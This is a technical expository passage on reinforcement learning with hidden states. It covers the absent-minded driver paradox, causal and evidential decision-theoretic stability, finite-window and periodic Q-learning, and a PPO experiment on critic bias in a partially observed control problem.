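Philosophers associate the second habit with *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes. A policy is stable for such a reasoner if, at every observation it reaches, each action it uses there has the highest value. The theorem is that every memoryless policy with the highest expected return from the start is stable.

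The proof uses the slope of the return. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat each action's probability as a separate variable and show that

slope for action a at o = expected visits to o × causal value of a at o

Let c be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection and e the probability that he leaves, so the expected payoff is c² + 4ce. Its partial derivative is 2c + 4e with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both derivatives equal 8/3, which is the expected number of intersections visited (5/3) times an action value of 1.6.

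The rest of the argument is the same as for average reward. If a best policy used an action with a lower value than another, shifting a little probability to the better action would improve the policy. The argument depends only on small changes in probability. When the driver raises p slightly at both exits, the effect is the sum of the effects of raising it at each exit separately, plus a term too small to affect the slope. A driver who considers one visit at a time therefore gets the slope right, even though no memoryless policy can change p at only one visit.

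Piccione and Rubinstein proved the first version of the theorem in their original paper. In 2016, Taylor proved a version for environments with any number of hidden states and observations, provided that runs have a finite expected length. Tewolde and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with a 2022 account that covers both this kind of reasoner and an evidential rival. Tewolde and colleagues add that the stable policies are exactly those at which no small permitted change raises the return to first order. This is the local-optimality condition for average reward, applied to runs that end rather than to a process that continues forever.

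*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the one-visit approach to games with several forgetful players. It proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind, whereas under the usual definitions a finite game with forgetful players may have none.

### Stable plans that aren't the best

A stable policy need not be optimal. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for never leaving, his expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p². This is highest at p = 1, so he should never leave. But a driver who always leaves is sure that he is at the first exit, where leaving gives him 1. If he continued just this once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0. Always leaving is therefore also stable, even though its payoff is half the best possible.

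A third stable plan is p = 1/4. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so leaving is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and continuing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. Although the two actions tie, the driver's payoff is 0.875, the lowest for any p. A gradual learner wouldn't stay at this point, since the slightest disturbance would push it away. If it started below 1/4, it would end up always leaving.

The reasoning about one visit fails here because continuing pays only if the driver does it twice. Tewolde and colleagues give a sharper example, with actions L, C and R at one observation and X and Y at another. The expected return is

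5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y)

Always choosing C and X earns 0. Trying L or R once also earns 0, so the plan is stable, even though choosing L and R with equal probability would raise the return to 1.25.

### Evidential reasoning with halfer beliefs

An *evidential* decision theorist treats an action as evidence about other choices made in the same situation. If the driver decides to continue now, he concludes that he also continues at the other exit. Tewolde and colleagues pair this reasoning with halfer beliefs. The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders.

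For the driver, this pairing is simpler than its rival. Every trip reaches an exit, so seeing one doesn't change a halfer's probabilities for whole trips. If he imagines using p at both exits, his expected payoff is 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar. He can choose p = 2/3, which maximizes it, without first needing a policy to test. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, he chooses never to leave, which rules out the two bad plans.

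Exchanging the beliefs causes errors. Suppose the driver imagines changing both choices but uses visit-based beliefs, which he updates as he varies p. He then maximizes

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

This is the expected payoff multiplied by 2 and divided by the expected number of visits. Every trip with a payoff reaches both exits, so each payoff counts twice, and leaving early lowers the number of visits. The ratio is highest at p ≈ 0.53. It is also the true-value average that Singh and colleagues proposed as the value of an observation, so a learner that chose the policy maximizing it would make the same mistake.

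In *The absent-minded variations*, the narrator makes this mistake and then fixes it by adding a dead-end room after the first exit that looks the same and gives no reward. Every trip now has two visits, so the divisor is constant and the maximum moves to 2/3. The divisor doesn't matter to a causal reasoner, because it is the same for both actions when the policy is held fixed.

| What the driver imagines changing | Beliefs | Resulting p | Payoff | Worked out by |
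|---|---|---|---|---|
| this visit | visit-based | 2/3 | 1.33 | Piccione and Rubinstein |
| this visit | halfer | 0.74 | 1.32 | direct calculation |
| both visits | halfer, updated with p | 2/3 | 1.33 | direct calculation |
| both visits | visit-based, updated with p | 0.53 | 1.28 | a comment on Wei Dai's post |
| both visits | visit-based, held fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 | Piccione and Rubinstein |

Bets show the same pattern. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a problem with the structure of Sleeping Beauty, where each waking brings an offer to win $1.10 if the coin landed heads and lose $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who thinks only about the present waking accepts, and loses $0.45 on average because tails means losing $1 at each of two wakings. An evidential halfer realizes that accepting now means accepting twice after tails, and refuses. If heads paid $3 instead, accepting would gain $0.50 on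 average. An evidential thirder would still refuse, because they would count the second waking once in their beliefs and again in their losses. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both accept.

A learner that reasons as an evidential halfer averages over runs, while one that reasons as a causal thirder averages over visits. Perkins's method tests one action for a whole run, so it estimates values the way an evidential halfer would.

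Evidential halfers also have a stronger guarantee. Tewolde and colleagues state that every policy with the highest expected return is stable for an evidential halfer, and that every policy stable for an evidential halfer is also stable for a causal thirder. With only one observation, the policies stable for an evidential halfer are exactly the best ones, but with several observations, some of them may be worse. In the example with five actions, always choosing R and Y earns 1 and is stable for both reasoners. Reaching 1.25 requires changing the rules at both observations together, but an evidential halfer changes only one at a time. If no run contains the same observation twice, the two kinds of reasoner agree completely. In the two-step example with the forgotten choice, both could get stuck at 0 then 0.

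The stronger guarantee is harder to get. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single observation and very short runs. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can reliably get close to an evidential halfer's stable policy either. Finding a causal thirder's stable policy is probably easier, at least when a lower limit on the expected visits is easy to compute. It belongs to a class of problems that includes many searches for a point where gradient ascent would stop, though this class may still have no fast general method.

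In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer considers games in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. A causal thirder maximizes the total payoff expected in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives a set of bets on which evidential reasoners are certain to lose overall, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument needs an action to be evidence about choices made under different but symmetric observations. Tewolde and colleagues' definition excludes this because it holds the policy fixed at every other observation.

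## What memory changes, in theory and in experiments

The absent-minded driver's only problem is that he can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. If he tied a string around his finger at the first exit, he could continue there, leave at the second, and get a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. His table would have one row for "no string" and one for "string", each covering a single hidden state. Q-learning would then find the right values under any behavior policy that kept trying both actions.

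Memory rarely identifies the hidden state completely. A robot's last four camera images, for example, usually rule out some states but leave more than one possible, so each action value in the table is still an average over the remaining states.

### The same averages over longer histories

Let z be the agent state, the learner's summary of its past. The convergence theorem that Sinha and colleagues proved for a fixed behavior policy covers this case too. The limit solves the same equation as before, with agent states in place of observations in the averaged MDP:

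r̄(z, a) = Σ P(s | z) r(s, a), summing over hidden states s

P̄(z′ | z, a) = Σ P(s | z) P(o′ | s, a), summing over s and over every o′ that leads from z to z′

The weights P(s | z) still depend on the behavior policy.

If the delivery robot's agent state is its last two images, and the ramp and the elevator look different, "ramp, then corridor" has all its weight on the north corridor and "elevator, then corridor" has all its weight on the south. The entries for driving forward are 9 and 0 respectively, and sending more deliveries to the south side no longer changes them. Remembering the last action has the same effect on the weights in the two-state loop, and Q-learning then learns to alternate.

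In these examples the memory identifies the hidden state, but Sinha and Mahajan use a window of recent observations and actions as their simple example of an agent state that may not meet the conditions for being as good as a true state. The important question is then how much reward the agent loses because of the remaining uncertainty.

### How a starting belief fades

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, answered this question for agents that remember a fixed window of recent history. The agent state is the latest observation together with the N observations and N actions before it, so N = 0 is the memoryless case.

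The weights for a window are a belief about the hidden state. At the start of the window, this belief is the long-run distribution of hidden states under the exploring policy. Bayes' rule then updates it for each action and observation in the window. The learner never does this calculation, but its table converges as if it had.

An observer who remembered everything would make the same updates from a better starting belief, one based on what happened before the window. The cost of forgetting therefore depends on how much the starting belief still matters at the end of the window. *Filter stability* means that its influence fades as observations arrive. (Engineers call the rule that updates the belief a filter.)

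One of Kara and Yüksel's examples is a machine that is either working or broken. Without a repair, a broken machine stays broken with probability 0.9, and a working one breaks with probability 0.4. A repair lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1. A sensor reports the machine's condition correctly 70% of the time.

Suppose one explorer repairs the machine at random on 10% of steps and another on 90%. In the long run, the machine is broken 74% of the time under the first and 26% under the second. If the sensor reads "working", Bayes' rule gives the first explorer's table a weight on "broken" of

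0.3 × 0.74 / (0.3 × 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.26) = 0.55

and the second explorer's table a weight of 0.13. Now let the window grow, with a repair at every step and a reading of "working" every time:

| Past steps in the window (N) | Weight on "broken", 10% repairs | Weight on "broken", 90% repairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
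| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The two tables still have different limits at N = 3, but for this window the difference hardly matters.

Kara and Yüksel bound the speed of this fading with two numbers. The first, δ_T, measures how far the dynamics blur the difference between hidden states. For two hidden states and one action, take the smaller of the two probabilities of each next state and add these up. δ_T is the lowest such sum over all pairs and actions, which is 0.5 for the machine. The second, δ_O, is the same quantity for the sensor, here 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. On average, the distance between two beliefs shrinks at each step at least by the factor

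α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O) = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7

If α is below 1, the greedy policy's expected loss, compared with the best policy with unlimited memory, is at most

4 c α^N / (1 − γ)²

where c is the largest possible cost of one step. (They use costs instead of rewards, and count them only once the window is full.) The exploring policy doesn't appear in the bound. It still affects the limit, because it sets the starting belief, but the harm it can do shrinks exponentially with N.

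The bound is loose. In the machine example, a repair costs 3 and a broken machine costs 1 per step, so c = 4. With γ = 0.8, the bound is 400 × 0.7^N. No policy can have a total discounted cost above 20, so the bound is uninformative until N = 9. A table for N = 9 has about a million entries, one for each combination of ten readings, nine past actions and one current action. Kara and Yüksel note that the amount of data needed also grows exponentially with N.

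Their simulations suggest that short windows do better than this. They tried N = 0, 1 and 2 in three versions of the machine problem, and the loss fell even in two versions where α is 1.26 and the bound doesn't apply. However, they used the lowest cost among their learned policies as the best possible cost, so the best window had zero loss by construction.

### Where the guarantee fails

The formula for α relies on randomness in the dynamics. In the two-state loop, each action leads to the same next state from either starting state, so δ_T = 1, α = 0, and one step of memory is enough. In most deterministic environments, two hidden states lead to two different next states, so δ_T = 0 and α is at least 1.

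In the T-shaped maze, only the signal at the start shows which arm holds the goal. The goal never moves and the corridor gives no new information about it, so the signal stays relevant until the junction. If the corridor has 100 squares, an agent that remembers only the last 50 steps does no better at the junction than one with no memory.

At other times the formula is too pessimistic. If the machine's sensor were perfect, δ_O would be 0 and α would rise from 0.7 to 1, so the guarantee would disappear even though the problem would be fully observable. Kara and Yüksel describe α < 1 as sufficient but not necessary. They cite other results in which an informative sensor makes the filter stable, though these often don't give a rate.

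Exploration can also break the guarantee. If the environment never enters some hidden state in the long run under the exploring policy, the starting belief gives that state a probability of zero. Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the window contains, so the values in the table ignore the state even if a later policy enters it. Kara and Yüksel avoid this by requiring that exploration can reach every hidden state from every other.

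Even without memory, a learner can reduce the harm from aliasing by making the hidden states behind each observation more alike. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, apply the theory of hidden states to a learner that sees a continuous quantity but sorts it into bins. Each bin works like an observation, and the positions within it are the hidden states. The exploring policy still sets the weights within each bin. But if the dynamics and costs vary continuously, all positions in a narrow bin have similar consequences, and the learned policy approaches the best one as the bins shrink.

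### One table for each phase of a cycle

The theorem for windows requires step sizes that weight all visits to a table entry equally. Kara and Yüksel explain why with an environment that alternates between two hidden states. A learner that updated its table only on odd-numbered steps would always update in the same state, so its values would describe only that state.

*Periodic Q-learning*, which Sinha and colleagues introduced, makes deliberate use of this effect. The learner keeps L tables and moves through them in a cycle. At a step in phase ℓ, it updates only table ℓ:

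Q_ℓ(z, a) ← Q_ℓ(z, a) + α[r + γ max Q_ℓ₊₁(z′, ·) − Q_ℓ(z, a)]

where α is again the step size and the table after the last is the first. The behavior policy may also change with the phase. Each table then has its own weights P_ℓ(s | z), and the limit solves one linked set of equations. In effect, the learner adds a clock to its agent state. The clock doesn't record anything the learner has seen, but it can still be evidence about the hidden state.

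Sinha and colleagues use an endless row of positions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, to show how much a clock can help. Action 0 is correct at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, with gaps that keep growing by one, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the learner one position forward. A wrong action gives −1 and sends it back to position 1. The learner sees only whether its position is odd or even.

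With γ = 0.9, a learner that knew its position would get a return of 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy gets 4.02, and random choice adds almost nothing. An exhaustive search found a policy with a period of 3 that gets 7.48 and one with a period of 9 that gets 9.61. A longer period isn't always better. The best policy with a period of 4 gets only 6.18, because it can't reproduce a cycle of three.

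A clock can replace a long memory. In the T-shaped maze, the learner can set off at once if it sees the first signal and wait one step if it sees the second. It then moves through the corridor on two steps out of every three. It reaches the junction in a different phase for each signal, so it can use the phase to choose which way to turn. A clock with period 3 works for a corridor of any even length, whereas a window has to be longer than the corridor.

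These policies came from search and construction. To test what the algorithm learns, Sinha and colleagues returned to the problem with six hidden states in which ordinary Q-learning had earned between 0 and 2.633, depending on the behavior policy. The best deterministic policy with a period of 2 gets 6.793. They ran periodic Q-learning with three behavior policies:

| Probability of action 0 at the first observation, by phase | Probability of action 0 at the second observation, by phase | Discounted return of the greedy policy |
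|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.8, then 0.2 | 6.793 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.532 |

The first behavior policy led to the best policy in the class, with more than twice the return of any deterministic memoryless policy. The second behavior policy ignores the phase, so both tables had the same weights and the clock made no difference.

The third policy is the first one started one step later, so in the long run the two should produce the same pair of tables in the opposite order. If so, the drop from 6.793 to 0.532 comes only from starting the same cycle at the wrong step. A clock helps when it is synchronized with the environment, but the learning rule does not ensure that it is. Sinha and colleagues describe the choice of a good periodic behavior policy as unexplored. More phases also mean more tables, each of which learns from only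 one step in L.

### Tuning the memory itself

The learner could also adjust the rule that summarizes its past. In *Adaptive Agent Design* (September 2026), soft Q-learning runs separately for each setting of this rule. Each setting groups histories differently, so the values the table converges to depend on the setting, even if the logged data stay the same.

The table's values are therefore a poor measure of how good its summary is, since a bad summary can produce an averaged MDP with high values. Instead, the method runs each policy in the real environment and compares the actual returns. The result can still fall short of the best possible policy. The entropy bonus contributes a gap of at most τ ln(number of actions)/(1 − γ), where τ is the size of the bonus, so the designer can make this gap small. A second gap comes from what the summary leaves out and from averaging under the behavior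 policy, and it has no known bound in a general environment.

In the paper's small experiment, the environment shows one of three targets, then sends blank observations until the learner has to choose the matching action. The learner has only two agent states, and its summary rule is an adjustable mixture of three basic update rules. A search over a grid of mixtures found a best reward of 0.474. Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to all earlier trials, matched that reward, while a local search got stuck at 0.191. With more agent states, the reward rose until there were three, one for each target, and then leveled off.

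The choice of data changed the best reward modestly, from 0.489 with uniformly random actions to 0.448 when the behavior policy chose one action 90% of the time. The first figure is above the supposed maximum of 0.474, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. This also makes the benefit of tuning uncertain, because three identical copies of one update rule, which leave nothing to tune, scored 0.462.

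### A control problem with an exact solution

All these results suggest that a better summary should lead to better values. Idil Gözel tested this for deep learning in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (August 2026), using the control problem in which actor-critic learners drift away from the best memoryless controller. The problem is simple enough to solve exactly. The visible coordinate x and the hidden coordinate y follow

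dx/dt = y + u

dy/dt = −y − 0.3x + noise

where u is the controller's push. The controller reads x every 0.05 time units and holds its push constant in between. Cost accumulates at the rate x² + u². A memoryless controller uses u = −kx, where k is the strength of the push.

The best memoryless controller (k = 1.65) has an average cost of 0.2196. This is 10.4% higher than the 0.1989 of the ideal controller, which estimates y from everything it has observed. Memory can improve the policy itself by no more than this gap.

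The potential loss from learning is larger. With a critic that bootstraps after one step, the updates balance only at k = 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, 35% above the best memoryless cost. If the critic sees both coordinates, the actor stays at k = 1.65.

The critic fits a parabola to future cost as a function of x, which is the right shape because the true costs in this problem are quadratic. But at k = 1.65 the fitted coefficient of x² is 16.7, while Gözel gives the true value as 1.11.

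### Why the parabola is too steep

The figure of 1.11 describes what happens when we move x away from zero by hand and leave the hidden coordinate alone. The controller removes about 8% of the displacement at each step (k × 0.05), so the extra cost soon ends.

The critic's data contain no such experiment. In its data, x is usually far from zero because the hidden coordinate has pushed it there and is still pushing. On average, the hidden push almost exactly balances the controller's. Gözel shows that some such balance must hold in any process that has settled down, since otherwise the typical size of x would keep growing or shrinking. As a result, successive observations have a correlation ρ of about 0.996, and large values of x seem to persist.

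The formula for the critic's curvature shows the effect:

curvature = 0.05 × (1 + k²) / (1 − γρ²)

The numerator is the extra cost of one step per unit of x². The denominator accounts for the later steps, assuming that a fraction ρ² of the excess in x² remains after each one. With γ = 0.9975 and ρ² = 0.991, dividing by 1 − γρ² multiplies the cost of one step by about 90. If the excess shrank as fast as the controller alone would shrink it, the multiplier would be about 6.

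This is the same error the averaged MDP makes. The first step of the prediction is correct, because the hidden coordinate is pushing outward at that moment. Bootstrapping then treats each later observation as if it came with a newly drawn hidden coordinate, which typically pushes outward again. The real push fades within about 20 steps. By then, only about a third of the original excess in x² remains in the real process, but the one-step critic predicts that 84% remains.

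A Monte Carlo critic would make a smaller error. It would average over the hidden values that usually accompany each x, giving a curvature of about 3. This is higher than 1.11 because the hidden push keeps x away from zero for a while. Even compared with 3, the bootstrapped curvature is more than five times too high.

The exaggerated curvature makes the actor push harder. A larger k also makes the fitted parabola steeper, so if the controller could act continuously, the updates would increase k indefinitely. They stop at 24.79 only because of the time between readings. At that value, k × 0.05 is 1.24, so each push overshoots zero by about a quarter of the starting distance. The final k is roughly inversely proportional to the interval between readings.

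At this point x stays close to zero, and nearly all the cost comes from canceling the hidden push. Gözel proves that the cost of such strong control depends almost entirely on the average squared size of the disturbance, which is 0.3 here. Five kinds of disturbance with the same strength and correlations over time led to final values of k between 8.75 and 29.88, but to costs between only 0.28 and 0.30.

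### Memory against look-ahead

The critic can use more real costs before switching to its own estimates. As in TD(λ), a parameter λ sets how many it uses on average. Gözel calculated where the learner settles for each λ and found that this point moves continuously toward the best memoryless controller as λ increases. At λ = 0.9 the cost is still 33% too high, and most of the excess disappears between 0.98 and 0.99. At λ = 0.999 the cost is 0.2198, almost the best possible without memory.

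Where this drop occurs depends on how long the hidden push lasts. In the cases Gözel calculated, the excess had halved when the look-ahead reached roughly two to three and a half times the hidden coordinate's correlation time (20 steps in the main example). A λ that is safe in one environment may therefore fail in another. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the main example and 3.9% if the hidden push fades twice as fast. No experiment has tested this prediction yet.

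Gözel then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, for ten million steps with five random seeds per setting. Some networks received only the current x, while others received the last 32 values of x, which cover 1.6 times the hidden coordinate's correlation time and contain the information needed to estimate that coordinate.

| λ | Average look-ahead | Predicted cost without memory | Median cost, one observation | Median cost, 32 observations |
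|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10 steps | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | about 80 steps | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

At λ = 0.9, adding 31 past observations lowered the median cost by only 0.001. Lengthening the look-ahead removed about 85% of the excess over the best memoryless cost for the networks without memory, and about 93% for those with memory. The networks with 32 observations could in principle have gone below 0.2196, toward the ideal 0.1989, but none did at any λ.

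One possible objection is that the networks failed at λ = 0.9 because their random exploration died out late in training. Gözel had expected this to be the cause and recorded a prediction that networks with a fixed amount of exploration would keep a good policy. All five lost it, and their costs ended between 0.344 and 0.360. With the same exploration and λ = 0.99, four of five kept it. Varying the amount of exploration over two orders of magnitude made no clear difference either. (The published code doesn't show when Gözel recorded the predictions, but a prediction that fails this badly gives little reason to suspect hindsight.)

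### Available memory and used memory

Under Kara and Yüksel's theorem, longer windows lead to nearly optimal policies, but in Gözel's experiment a window of 32 observations achieved almost nothing. These results are compatible because the theorem covers Q-learning with a table, a finite set of observations and a fixed exploring policy, while PPO uses networks and keeps changing its policy. The condition on α also fails in the control problem. Two values of the hidden coordinate that are far enough apart lead to next states with almost no overlap, and the sensor reads x exactly, so δ_T and δ_O are both 0 and α is 2.

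The difference between tables and networks probably matters most. A table has a separate entry for every window, so it separates two histories that end in the same observation even if nobody knows which part of the history is important. A network receives the same window as a list of numbers and has to learn which differences between lists matter. Until it does, it gives similar values to windows that need different ones, and the aliasing returns. Young and Sutton saw something similar in a network with too few hidden units, which merged inputs that were never identical.

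In this problem, the hidden push shows up in how x changes from one reading to the next, and these changes are also small. At the best memoryless setting, a typical change is about a tenth of the typical size of x, and part of it comes from the learner's random exploration. A network can fit most of the variation in its training targets from the latest reading alone. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it by examining what the trained networks compute.

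Tables are impractical for long histories, because 32 readings with two possible values each make more than four billion possible windows. Large problems need a method that treats similar histories alike, and its success depends on which histories it groups together.

Gözel's evidence covers one family of environments, one algorithm and one implementation, and it doesn't include recurrent networks, which build up their own summary as observations arrive. An earlier implementation of the same algorithm gave a different result, with networks that used stacked observations reaching the best memoryless cost after four million steps at λ = 0.9. The two programs initialize the networks, configure the optimizer and scale the observations differently, and Gözel hasn't determined which of these differences is responsible. Whether a network uses its memory may therefore depend on details that the theory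 of hidden states leaves out.
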